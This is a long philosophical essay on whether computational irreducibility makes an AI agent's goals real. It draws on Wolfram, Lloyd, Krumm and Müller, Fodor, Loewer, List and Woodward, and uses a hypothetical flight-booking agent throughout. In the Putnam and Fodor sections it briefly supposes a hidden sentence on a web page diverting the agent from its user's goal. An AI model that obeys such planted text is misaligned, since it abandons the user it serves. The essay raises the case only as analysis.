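The first term, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can find. The second measures what looks random to that observer. For a pseudorandom generator and any polynomial time limit, they prove that epiplexity is close to zero and the apparent randomness is close to n bits, although the sequence contains only k bits of real uncertainty. The same data can therefore be almost all structure to one observer and almost all noise to another.

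They also trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of an automaton. The models quickly learned rule 15, which is periodic, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly but steadily on rule 54, which produces moving structures that collide. Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30's output as inherently intractable with limited computation. But 48 steps on 64 cells take only 3,072 cell updates, which any computer can do almost instantly. The failure on rule 30 therefore reflects what those models could learn by that method, and another observer with very little computing power could easily predict the row.

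In another experiment on rule 54, one kind of model predicted the final row directly, while another could write out the rows in between. With small computing budgets the direct models did better, and the estimated length of the program they had learned grew with the budget. Finzi and colleagues think the direct models were learning more kinds of moving structures and the results of their collisions. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly became better and the estimated length dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule itself.

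So in this case the large-scale description was longer than the rule but faster to use. A test based on length alone would favour the rule over the moving structures. The result also fits C1 well, because the predictors used the large-scale description only until they had enough budget to simulate. A defender of C2 can answer that the structures kept moving and colliding in the rows whether or not a model tracked them. That is true, but then the reason for believing in them is that they behave regularly, and the argument no longer depends on the observer's budget.

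Finzi and colleagues expect this reversal to be rare for natural data, where extra computation usually reveals more structure. A language model also differs from rule 54 in that its low-level description is very long. A statement of its goals is shorter than 200 gigabytes of weights and quicker to use, if we don't count what the reader already knows, but it predicts less accurately.

### Wolfram's theory of observers

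In *Observer Theory*, Wolfram defines observing as "equivalencing", or treating many different states as the same. A piston measuring the pressure of a gas, for example, responds the same way to an immense number of molecular arrangements. Tracing the molecules would take an irreducible amount of computation, so observers with limited computing power call the motion random and describe the gas as a fluid. Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, and that observers survive by finding them. He also thinks that general relativity and quantum mechanics follow from the limited computing power of observers like us and our belief that we persist through time.

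Limited computing power explains why observers look for simple descriptions, but not why only some of those descriptions work. An observer can predict the future number of molecules in one chamber from the current number, but cannot predict future majority colours under rule 146 from the current ones, however much computing power they have.

People can make better predictions by choosing what to deal with. Wolfram notes that we avoid places with unpredictable natural forces and build shelters against them. Companies may do something similar with AI agents by keeping the models that behave as their stated goals suggest and retraining the others. If so, goal-level forecasts would succeed partly because of this selection, but the remaining models really would be predictable from their goals.

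### Objective limits and what they are limits on

The claim that low-level prediction is infeasible can be objective if it specifies a limit on the observer's computation. For example, "No observer with fewer than C operations can derive this output" describes a relation between a system and a class of observers, but its truth doesn't depend on what anyone believes, just as whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry doesn't.

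The opposing view is that such a claim is still a fact about observers, because changing C can change whether it is true. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* takes Dennett's idea in this direction and describes its view as structuralist and Kantian. On this view, people extract patterns from sensory data as they learn, and the everyday picture of the world represents a structure in that data. The patterns are not arbitrary, but they are patterns in what an observer receives.

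Berenstain's argument would avoid the dispute if the limit held for every possible observer, as Cantor's theorem does. For a network it doesn't, since a server can compute the output in seconds. A limit for all observers would have to be comparative, stating that no observer can get the exact output in essentially fewer operations than the network uses. That is P1, which nobody has proved for any large trained network.

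Even a proof would be evidence only about the network's arithmetic. The evidence about the agent's goals is how it responds when someone changes the list of flights or the wording of the request, and that response is the same for every observer.

Claims of hardness can also turn out to be false. Pseudorandom generators exist only if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 overturned another widely used assumption about what computers cannot do, though it did not settle that question. Suppose somebody found a way to compute the booking agent's exact answers with a thousandth of the operations. If its goals were real only because no such shortcut existed, the discovery would show that it had never had any. Yet the agent would book the same flights as before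 and respond the same way to a change in fares.

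## Whether every predictor must contain the agent

A defender of C2 needs something other than the difficulty of prediction to connect irreducibility with agency. Most such attempts come from writing on free will, and most start from how hard a decision is to predict. The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller start instead from what a successful predictor must contain.

### Wolfram on apparent freedom

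Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that people call behaviour free mainly when they cannot readily predict it. We treat an animal's simple response to a stimulus as a reflex and start to speak of decisions only when its behaviour gets more complicated. An irreducible system meets this standard even when it follows fixed rules with no randomness or outside influence. Wolfram shows a cellular automaton that seems to decide to do this or that, and he concludes that irreducibility is "the ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will."

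The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will may seem free without being free. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, quote his verdict that Wolfram's account is "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". In the terms of the argument from costly prediction, Wolfram has offered a reason for C1 but none for C2.

Bringsjord's further claim that Wolfram never even hints that our decisions are in fact free is slightly unfair. In a note to the book, Wolfram Science's *Responsibility [and free will]*, Wolfram argues that the outcome of an irreducible process in the brain can seem largely free of the underlying rules. He thinks it is then reasonable to regard the process itself as responsible for the action, and so to hold the person responsible. But the outcome of an irreducible process follows from its rules and starting state as strictly as any other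 outcome does, and differs only in how much work it takes to find out. Wolfram also suggests that young children and animals are less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated, which seems to conflict with his own principle that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated.

### Lloyd's deciders

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, replaces Wolfram's conjecture with theorems. His "decider" is a Turing machine that receives a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no or runs for ever. No single method can predict every decider on every question, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Prediction becomes possible if we count no answer within a fixed time as a no. But the diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem shows that any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide.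 The same holds for a decider that uses such a method on itself. Lloyd thinks people feel free, even if the world is deterministic, because in general they cannot find out what they will decide any faster than by deciding.

Lloyd also claims that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, do at least as much computation as we do. The theorem does not show this, because it limits only methods that work for all deciders. Lloyd himself recalls a restaurant in Santa Fe where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order. Her method only had to work for one decider and one question, and it took almost no computation.

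A language model with fixed weights is likewise one decider, so the theorem does not support P1. The theorem also allows a prediction to arrive before the decision, because it concerns the number of operations, not the time they take. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than the brain runs and presents the decision before the person reaches it.

Lloyd ends with a test of four questions that a system asks itself. Am I a decider? Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can I model my own behaviour and that of others? Can I predict my own decisions? A system that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will, though Lloyd leaves open whether the belief is true. A thermostat fails because it has only two states and cannot model itself, while a phone's operating system seems to pass.

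### A breakfast in a safe

Krumm and Müller's thought experiment sets aside the question of speed. John Smith is a talented and emotional cook who chooses each morning among thousands of possible breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup, and on others he remembers his travels in Vietnam and makes pho.

Suppose physics is deterministic and computable. One night, scientists scan everything in John's flat, including his brain, and program a powerful computer to simulate the flat until morning. They don't know how long the simulation will take, so they lock the computer and the scan in a secure safe before they start it. Nothing that happens in the flat afterwards can influence the result.

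Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, consider two endings. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, the scientists can tell John that witnesses saw it predict the omelette half an hour before he thought of his wife. If it finishes after breakfast, they can invite him to watch them open the safe, then tell him that his physical state the night before determined everything that happened inside the safe, so his thoughts that morning made no difference.

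Krumm and Müller argue that we should draw the same conclusion about John's free will in both cases. Something has reproduced his decision, apparently without the thoughts and feelings that he regards as its source, and this is as worrying at noon as at seven in the morning. If speed mattered, the scientists could take away John's freedom by using a faster computer.

On their view, it matters instead whether the computer in the safe had to represent those thoughts and feelings. If it could predict the omelette by completely unrelated means, John has reason to worry. But perhaps every successful simulation must, in some sense, also think about his late wife. We could then identify John with the functionally relevant structures in his brain rather than the particular matter that makes it up. In that case, the safe would have contained a second representation of John, and John would have been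 the source of the decision in both places.

### The conjecture and its obstacles

Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood. To define it, they treat John as a Turing machine T whose input x is the state of the flat the night before, and the computer in the safe as a universal machine U. If p is a description of T, then

U(p, x) = T(x).

They conjecture that, for a large class of machines T, every universal machine U can produce T's output on most inputs only by containing copies of T's successive states, in some suitable form and at suitable moments, as it runs. This property, sourcehood, is stronger than irreducibility, which rules out only predictors that are faster than the process. Sourcehood also rules out slow predictors that get the right answer by some unrelated route.

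The universal machines in textbooks behave as the conjecture requires. Frederick Hennie's, for example, keeps the rules, memory and current state of the machine T it simulates in marked places on its tape, and updates them one step of T at a time. A simple rule for reading the tape recovers every state of T in order.

The conjecture can't hold for every T. For example, a machine might compute an enormous prime number and then halt without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise this program's description and halt at once with the same empty output. Krumm and Müller therefore limit the conjecture to machines that are neither trivial nor extremely inefficient, but they don't define this class exactly.

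Defining when U "contains" a state of T is also hard. If any computable read-out rule may extract the state, then even a clock that ignores its input and adds one mark to its tape at each step simulates every machine. The rule can count the marks, run T for that many steps and report the result, so the rule does all the computing. Limiting the rule's running time does not help, because running T for t steps takes time roughly proportional to t, and the rule already needs about that long to read t marks.

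Other machines contain T in a form that no simple rule can read. Krumm and Müller sketch one that simulates T faithfully but scrambles T's memory with a sequence of bits that takes exponentially long to compute, unscrambling only the cell it is working on. A read-out rule would have to do a huge calculation to find the simulation. Limiting the difficulty of the read-out rule would therefore wrongly count the clock as containing T and wrongly exclude the scrambled simulation.

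Their final proposal is that the read-out rule must preserve structure: states of T that differ only slightly must correspond to states of U that differ only slightly. The clock fails this test because, for some machines T, each clock state has far too few neighbours to represent all the neighbours of the corresponding state of T. The scrambled machine seems to pass, since changing one bit of T's memory changes one bit of the scrambled copy.

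But Krumm and Müller have no satisfactory definition of "differ only slightly", and suspect that any definition may have to depend on the machine. The conjecture remains unproved mainly because nobody has yet stated it precisely.

The condition's scope is another difficulty. Merge sort and heapsort are two standard, fast methods for sorting a list, and they rearrange the items in different ways. Someone could build a universal machine that recognises a particular merge sort program and runs heapsort instead. The outputs would be the same, but merge sort's intermediate lists would never appear. So merge sort is not the source of its outputs in the required sense, although it is neither trivial nor very inefficient. By the same reasoning, a program belongs to the class only if every program with the same outputs passes through the first program's states, and nobody has shown this for any interesting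 program. In the 2021 paper, Krumm and Müller allowed that John might meet the condition for many universal machines but not for all. That weaker claim is easier to believe, but some predictor could then do without John.

### What a predictor of the booking agent would contain

If the conjecture held for the booking agent, it would support C2 even against Dennett's Martians and Laplace's demon. An argument from the amount of computation needed cannot do this, because they can calculate as much as they like. Even if the demon worked out the agent's answers without ever thinking of flights, its calculation would still include a replica of the agent, with whatever goals the agent has. (A table of stored answers is an exception, but presumably someone could fill it in only by running the agent.)

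This is plainly true for a copy of the network. Given the same inputs, the copy computes the same internal values, apart from rounding, so if the original has goals, the copy has them too. Even here, "functionally relevant" needs interpretation. A computer that uses Strassen's method to multiply matrices skips many of the individual multiplications, so the layers could be part of the agent in this sense, but those multiplications could not.

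It is much less certain that a predictor must contain the agent if it predicts only the outcome. The ten-line program that sorts fares could predict which flight the agent books without computing anything like a forward pass. A defender of sourcehood could reply that the program contains the relevant feature, because it compares prices and picks the lowest. But if that is enough to contain the agent's goal, then the program has the goal too, which few realists about agents would want to accept. If having the goal requires more, then the program can predict the booking without containing the goal.

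It is harder to judge whether a distilled model contains the agent. It might acquire something like the original's goals by imitating its answers, or it might reach the same bookings through a patchwork of habits. Sussillo and Barak's recurrent networks offer some support for the first possibility, since they shared their fixed points despite very different weights. Blandfort and Pawar got their best forecasts from averages of other models' behaviour. These averages contain no representation of the model being predicted, but the forecasts were only moderately accurate.

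The conjecture is most plausible for exact predictions, where the predictor reproduces nearly everything in the network, including any goals. It is least plausible for the rough predictions that people actually make from goals. Proving it for exact outputs would show that if the agent has goals, every exact predictor must contain them, but showing that the agent has goals would still require separate evidence.

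### Azadi's model and agents that stop

Azadi claims to prove a direct connection between autonomy and irreducibility. The argument is that an autonomous agent must be universal (Turing-complete), that some questions about its future are therefore undecidable, and that this undecidability makes its behaviour irreducible. The last step fails because no single starting state is undecidable, and there are problems earlier in the argument too.

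Azadi defines an agent as autonomous if its internal state does not depend only on its present input, its own internal logic contributes to its actions, and it can both sense and change its surroundings. A thermostat with a timer, which switches the furnace off after an hour even if the room is still cold, seems to meet all three conditions, and it is completely predictable. The proof of Turing-completeness also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. Carrying out any given computation is one such goal, so this assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. The proof does not cover the booking agent, which only has to book flights.

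Time limits cause more trouble for Azadi's theory. If the booking agent stops after a week, every question about that run is decidable, because anyone with a copy and the same inputs can run it to the end. Azadi's proof includes a lemma that the behaviour of any system that is not Turing-complete is decidable. Every physical system has limited memory, and every person has a limited life, so the theory, strictly applied, implies that nobody is autonomous. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, and leaves systems with bounded resources to future work.

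Azadi also denies that any AI system can have genuine agency. The paper offers no proof of this, and cites the biologist Johannes Jaeger for the view that AI cannot escape its algorithmic framework. But Azadi's own "minimal agent" is an algorithm, with a set of states and a rule for moving between them, and in the central proof it imitates a universal Turing machine. If being algorithmic rules out agency, the minimal agent is not an agent either. A language model that keeps notes, searches websites and makes bookings meets the three conditions at least as well as the thermostat does. Azadi's adapted version of computational sourcehood does require an agent to maintain itself by harnessing energy and to use "organic codes" like the genetic code. Those requirements may well exclude software, but they have nothing to do with irreducibility.

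### "An expensive determination is still a determination"

*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026) rejects computational difficulty as a basis for agency. It holds that an agent is the ultimate source of a choice only if the complete state of things beforehand does not already fix the outcome. On this view, a fixed internal policy still determines what an agent does, even if the policy takes so long to evaluate that nobody can predict the agent. The same objection applies to Krumm and Müller. Even if every predictor of John had to contain John, his state the night before would still have determined his choice of the omelette.

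This is a sound objection to inferring an open future from the fact that prediction takes a lot of computation, but Krumm and Müller do not make that inference. They ask whether a decision can be the agent's own in a deterministic world, and Clech's definition of ultimate sourcehood rules that out from the start. The booking agent could never qualify under that definition, because its weights, inputs and random numbers together fix every token, and Clech attributes a choice made by an independent randomiser to chance, not to the agent.

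C2 requires much less, since a system can have real goals that earlier events fixed, just as a river has a real course. But Clech's slogan has a counterpart that does threaten P3, namely that a derivation requiring a great deal of computation is still a derivation. If the arithmetic entails the booking, it does so whether or not anyone has the computing power to work it out. The argument from computational difficulty doesn't answer this objection. Krumm and Müller's conjecture would, if true, because the derivation itself would contain the agent.

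Clech also raises a familiar problem about manipulation. If someone has secretly designed a person's character and way of reasoning, many people feel that the person's choices are not fully their own, even if the person responds sensibly to reasons and nobody is coercing them. This is the normal situation for language models, because developers deliberately shape their dispositions in training. A predictor of a manipulated agent would have to contain it just as fully as a predictor of any other agent, so computational sourcehood does not depend on where an agent's goals came from. This is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Wolfram did, to get from irreducibility to responsibility, but not for C2, since goals that someone else instilled are still goals.

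## Cases that separate irreducibility from agency

According to P3, how much computation low-level prediction takes bears on whether a description by goals is autonomous. We can test this by looking for irreducible systems without goals or reducible systems with goals, and by changing how much a system computes while keeping its goals the same. Small programs are useful here because we can count their steps.

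### A billion hashes

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, is designed to turn any text into a 256-bit string that looks random and changes completely if one letter of the text changes. Suppose a program applies SHA-256 to a text, then to the result, and so on, a billion times. Each application needs the previous output, so extra processors don't help, and one fast processor takes a minute or two. Nobody has published a quicker way to find the last value. The chain must eventually repeat because there are finitely many possible outputs, but if SHA-256 behaves like a randomly chosen function, this typically takes about 4 × 10³⁸ steps. A run of a billion steps therefore almost certainly contains no cycle that a predictor could use.

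Nobody has proved that this chain has no shortcut, but the case for P1 is at least as good here as for any neural network. Yet attributing a goal to the chain doesn't help anyone predict it. If we say it "wants" to reach its billionth value, we still need the whole run to find out what that value is. Irreducibility is therefore not sufficient for agency. The same is true of people. As List points out, judges hold people responsible for a planned crime but not for harm they cause while sleepwalking. Yet the planner is often easier to predict than the sleepwalker.

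P3 also requires a description that predicts successfully. The chain lacks one, but we can easily supply it. Suppose somebody runs the chain from a particular text, finds that the last value ends in 7, and calls that text a "seven-ender". Anyone who hears the label can predict the last digit at once, while no known low-level derivation predicts it without the billion steps. So P3 counts the description as autonomous. That is harmless in the sense of C1, since a person with only a pencil does need the label. But the label only records a result that somebody has already computed. About one text in 16 is a seven-ender, and as far as anyone knows these texts have nothing else in common. A network's goals are more than labels of this kind only if they also let us predict cases that nobody has run yet.

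### Players, thermostats and a giant table

Legal play in noughts and crosses can produce 5,478 positions, and the game is unfinished in 4,520 of them. A program can avoid ever losing by playing out every possible continuation before each move. From an empty board, it would examine 549,946 positions, counting a position again each time a different order of moves leads to it.

A goal describes this program very well. "It wants to win or, failing that, to draw" predicts that it will complete a line when it can and block its opponent's line when it must. Somebody could also run the program once for each of the 4,520 positions, store the moves in a table of a few kilobytes, and then predict any move with a single lookup. This shortcut makes the program reducible, so irreducibility is not necessary for a useful description by goals either.

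A thermostat is a simpler example. Suppose it switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. We can say that it wants the room to be at about 20 degrees and believes that the room is too cold, but we can predict the switch just as well by comparing the temperature with those two thresholds. Many philosophers would deny that a thermostat has wants, so it is weaker evidence than the noughts-and-crosses player. A defender of P3 might deny that either has wants, because real agents are more flexible.

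In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible way a typed conversation of limited length could go. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block judged that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would converse as well as an intelligent person.

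We can also imagine a lookup table for the booking agent, with a stored answer for every text it could receive. If we shuffled the flights or reworded the request, the table would respond exactly as the network does. If the table has the goal of finding a cheap flight, an agent can have goals even when a single lookup predicts what it will do. If Block is right and the table has no such goal, we cannot establish from behaviour alone that the network has one.

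The second possibility seems to help the defender, because the table appears to lack computation. Azadi similarly says that real agency means generating new solutions rather than retrieving pre-computed ones. But the table also lacks structure that many cases share. Its entries for flights to Lisbon and Porto are unconnected, so changing one would leave the other as it was. In a network, changing the weights that compare prices would probably affect both. A fast program can have as much shared structure as a slow one. For example, the ten-line program that sorts fares uses the same comparison for every city.

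### The same goals with more or less computation

Suppose the booking agent's software runs the billion-step hash chain after every token and throws the result away. A 1,000-token answer that took seconds now takes about a day. Anyone who wants to predict the answer can skip the chains, so the padded agent is reducible even if the original was not. It still books the same flights and responds the same way to a change in fares.

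Removing computation can make a reducible system irreducible. A noughts-and-crosses program that examines every continuation is reducible, but a lookup table that makes the same moves is not, because no method is shorter than one lookup. Under P3, the goal of not losing would then be a candidate for autonomy in the table but not in the program.

The defender can avoid this result by counting a system as irreducible only if even the fastest program for the same task takes a lot of computation. Padding the program then makes no difference. But we can also pad the task. Suppose the agent must end each answer with a 64-digit code, computed by running the hash chain on the answer's text. As far as anyone knows, predicting the exact output now takes a minute or two longer, yet nobody would say that the agent's goals have become more real. The defender could reasonably ignore the code because it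 has nothing to do with flights. But then only part of the output counts, and the fare-sorting program may be able to predict that part with very little computation.

### What a defender can still say

Irreducibility might be one of several conditions for agency. Huneman treats emergence this way, requiring order as well as irreducibility. An account of agency that did the same would correctly exclude the hash chain, which has no order that anyone can use. But it would also exclude the noughts-and-crosses program, and it would have trouble with the glider gun, which is regular and has a shortcut. A defender of this account has to explain why a description that meets every other condition should lose its autonomy when somebody finds a faster method.

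Generality best explains why heavy computation might go with agency. A lookup table can play noughts and crosses, but a table of answers to every possible request would not fit in the universe. A system that can deal with almost any request therefore has to work out many of its answers as requests arrive, so heavy computation may be a reliable sign of general agency. This is a good argument that general agents compute a lot, but it doesn't show that no other program could do the same work with less computation, as irreducibility requires.

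Alternatively, the defender can give up the claim that irreducibility makes goals real and instead use irreducibility to explain why people still talk about them. If a person could predict a network's answers with a short calculation, talk of its goals might fade, much as heating engineers describe thermostats by their switching temperatures. This is a plausible account of C1, but it leaves out other causes. People say that a noughts-and-crosses program "wants the corner" although a small table would predict its moves, probably because a goal is easier to remember than 4,520 entries. Because many models' weights are secret, people would also keep talking about those models' goals even if the arithmetic were short.

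### Putnam's peg

Older arguments for autonomy do not depend on the amount of computation. One comes from Hilary Putnam's essay *Philosophy and Our Mental Life*, which Moser and Trout (1994) reprinted in *Contemporary Materialism*. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch high goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the peg and the board are rigid and the peg's face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner.

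Someone could instead calculate the motion of every atom in the peg and the board. Putnam thinks this would be a terrible explanation, if it explained anything, because it would mix the shape and rigidity with countless facts that make no difference. A peg of oak and a peg of steel behave the same way, although their atoms differ. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The argument would be just as good even if the atomic calculation took no effort.

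Goals could explain a network's behavior in the way that shape and rigidity explain the peg's. To establish this, researchers would have to show that networks with different weights but the same goal act alike, which they can test by training several networks separately. They would also need a counterpart of rigidity, a property that guarantees that the remaining details will not interfere. We can check that a peg is rigid by pressing on it, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a sentence hidden on a web page will divert an agent from its goal.

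### Fodor's laws and Loewer's two worlds

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned multiple realisability into a general account of the sciences other than basic physics. His example is Gresham's law, by which people hoard the more valuable of two kinds of money with the same face value and spend the other. People may pay with strings of shell beads, banknotes or cheques. Every payment is a physical event, but a physical description covering all of them would be a long list of unrelated arrangements joined by "or".

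Fodor denies that such a list can take the place of "money" in a law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. So economics has laws that cannot be stated in the terms of physics, and Fodor attributes this to "the way the world is put together", not to our limited knowledge. This argument for C2 does not refer to the difficulty of prediction.

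Fodor's account suits networks in one respect, because it allows higher-level laws to have exceptions that the lower level explains. If a hidden instruction diverts the booking agent, the generalisation that it books what its user wants may survive, as long as the text and the weights explain the diversion. But without a limit on which exceptions are excusable, no failed forecast would count against the claim that the agent has a given goal. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, remarks that neither Fodor nor anyone else has explained how to tell an excusable exception from a real counterexample.

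A defender of C2 who relied on Fodor would need generalisations about goals that extend to new cases and hold for networks built in different ways. So far the generalisations are narrow. The preferences that Zhou and Ackerman measured predicted further choices very well but not how well the models worked.

Loewer's main objection is that Fodor's view treats autonomy as metaphysical, so that the laws of economics exist over and above those of physics, and that this makes the view very implausible. Autonomy may instead be only conceptual and epistemic, meaning that economists have their own concepts and can confirm a regularity without knowing how physics produces it.

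The argument compares two worlds with the same physical facts and physical laws. Gresham's law is an additional basic law in only one of them.

1. Physical facts determine who hoards what, so people hoard the same coins in both worlds, and the generalisation about hoarding is true in both.
2. Physical facts and laws also determine what would have happened if a government had not printed paper money, so this is the same in both worlds.
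3. Economists in either world can therefore explain hoarding by citing the generalisation, which supports the same claims about what would have happened.
4. Economists in both worlds will find the same evidence and make equally successful forecasts.

The additional law therefore makes no difference. Loewer allows one minor exception, for untestable claims about what would happen if physics itself were different.

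The same reasoning applies to two copies of the booking agent that would write the same tokens, even though one obeys an additional basic law connecting goals with actions. C2 therefore should not mean that goals add laws to the arithmetic, but it can still mean that the arithmetic produces a structure of goals and choices, regardless of what anyone can calculate. Loewer's epistemic view leaves room for this, because on that view the special sciences describe aspects of the structure that physical laws generate. But also on that view, scientists pick out those aspects because they are especially salient to us.

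Loewer also discusses what Laplace's demon would miss. The demon could calculate the physical state of Germany after the government issued masses of paper money in the 1920s without knowing that gold coins had disappeared. A "super" demon would also know which physical states realise which economic ones. Fodor and the philosopher Philip Kitcher think that even this demon would not see how the economic explanation generalises. Loewer replies that, for a law without exceptions, the demon could list all the states that realise the cause and check that each leads to a state that realises the effect.

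This reply shows that, for networks, nobody has a reliable rule for which texts or internal states realise the goal of finding the cheapest flight. With such a rule, researchers could check in the network's arithmetic whether states that realise this goal lead to cheap bookings.

### List's levels

List defends a stronger view than Loewer's. In an example from *The naturalistic case for free will part 2* (LSE, 2019), two taxi drivers take a passenger where the passenger wants to go. It would be very hard to say in physical terms what the events have in common, but the drivers' intentions explain both. List infers that the intentions are real. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* compares this to biologists believing in cells because their best explanations require them. According to a review of List's book *Why Free Will Is Real* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explanations by intentions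 are better than any that a lower-level science could ever offer. That claim does not depend on the limits of today's computers, but it is hard to establish for a network, since researchers can inspect all of its arithmetic and may yet find better explanations there.

List (2019), in *Levels*, develops the view formally. Each level has its own set of possible worlds, each of which settles all the facts at that level. A mapping takes every lower-level world to the higher-level world it realises, and many lower-level worlds may realise the same one. If a language has sentences that are true or false, anyone who takes it at face value must accept worlds that determine whether those sentences are true. List therefore calls a language a "marker" of an ontology. Heil, in *Levels of reality*, rejects the general practice of inferring features of the world from our descriptions of it, and argues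 that the special sciences can keep their status without levels of being.

List also argues from counting that higher-level descriptions are generally irreducible to lower-level ones. If there are infinitely many lower-level worlds, there are uncountably many sets of them, too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. A language has only countably many sentences, so lower-level sentences describe hardly any of these sets. A higher-level sentence is true in some set of lower-level worlds, and List thinks it would be a coincidence if a lower-level sentence described exactly that set.

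The argument is weak for networks. A network with a limited input length can receive only finitely many texts, so a long enough lower-level sentence could list every text that realises a given goal. If a program can recognise those texts, its code is a shorter description of the same set. List adds that such translations may be too long to be useful, but that is a problem for readers and supports only C1. The higher-level language also has only countably many sentences, so counting alone cannot show that lower-level sentences are unable to describe the same sets.

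A more relevant result in List's framework is that a system can be deterministic in detail and indeterministic at a higher level, because two detailed states may realise the same higher-level state and then lead to different higher-level states. If the booking agent always picks the likeliest token, the exact text and the web pages determine which flight it books. But two requests with the same goal-level summary may lead to different bookings, so both bookings are possible at the level of goals. In this sense, a deterministic network could have real alternatives. The difficulty is that these alternatives exist only because details outside the summary affect the booking.

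### When further detail makes no difference

*The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that multiple realisability does not justify the autonomy of the sciences in general, and appeals instead to which factors make a difference to an outcome. In *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), the philosopher James Woodward develops this idea around conditional irrelevance. A lower-level detail is conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing it makes no difference while the higher-level facts stay fixed. For example, the material of Putnam's peg is irrelevant to whether it fits through a hole once we have fixed its shape, size and rigidity.

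For the booking agent, the question is whether it would book a different flight if the details changed but the goal stayed the same. The wording of the request does matter, since it moved the rate of cheapest-flight bookings between 78 and 98 per cent in the earlier example. But if asking for the fastest flight instead reduced that rate to 10 per cent, changing the goal would matter much more than changing the wording. *Autonomy generalised* treats autonomy as a matter of degree in roughly this way, with some lower-level details becoming irrelevant once the higher-level facts are given.

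This standard is easier for a network to meet than closure because it concerns one outcome at a time. For example, a request's wording might affect the tone of the agent's reply but not its choice of flight. Researchers can test this by changing requests and web pages, and by changing the network's internal values in ways that should not change the goal. As with closure, they must label the goal independently, or they could dismiss any inconvenient result as a change of goal.

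Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's approach recommends explanations at the wrong level, sometimes one so high that they are almost empty. For example, such an explanation of a cheap booking might be that the booking agent was in a state that leads to cheap bookings. Given that state, no further detail affects whether the booking is cheap, but the explanation only restates the outcome. A goal avoids this problem if it also predicts other things, such as which sites the agent will visit and what it will do when a flight sells out.

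Conditional irrelevance alone does not make something an agent, since Putnam's peg has no goals and the fare-sorting program probably has none. To justify describing a network as an agent, researchers would have to show that goals and beliefs predict its behavior better than a simpler higher-level description, such as a rule to pick the lowest number on the page. They could give the network false information about a fare, or offer it a cheap flight that lands in the wrong city. If it follows the plain rule, it should pick the lowest number in either case. If it wants a cheap flight to Lisbon, it should act on the false fare only until it learns the true one, and it should reject the flight to the wrong city.
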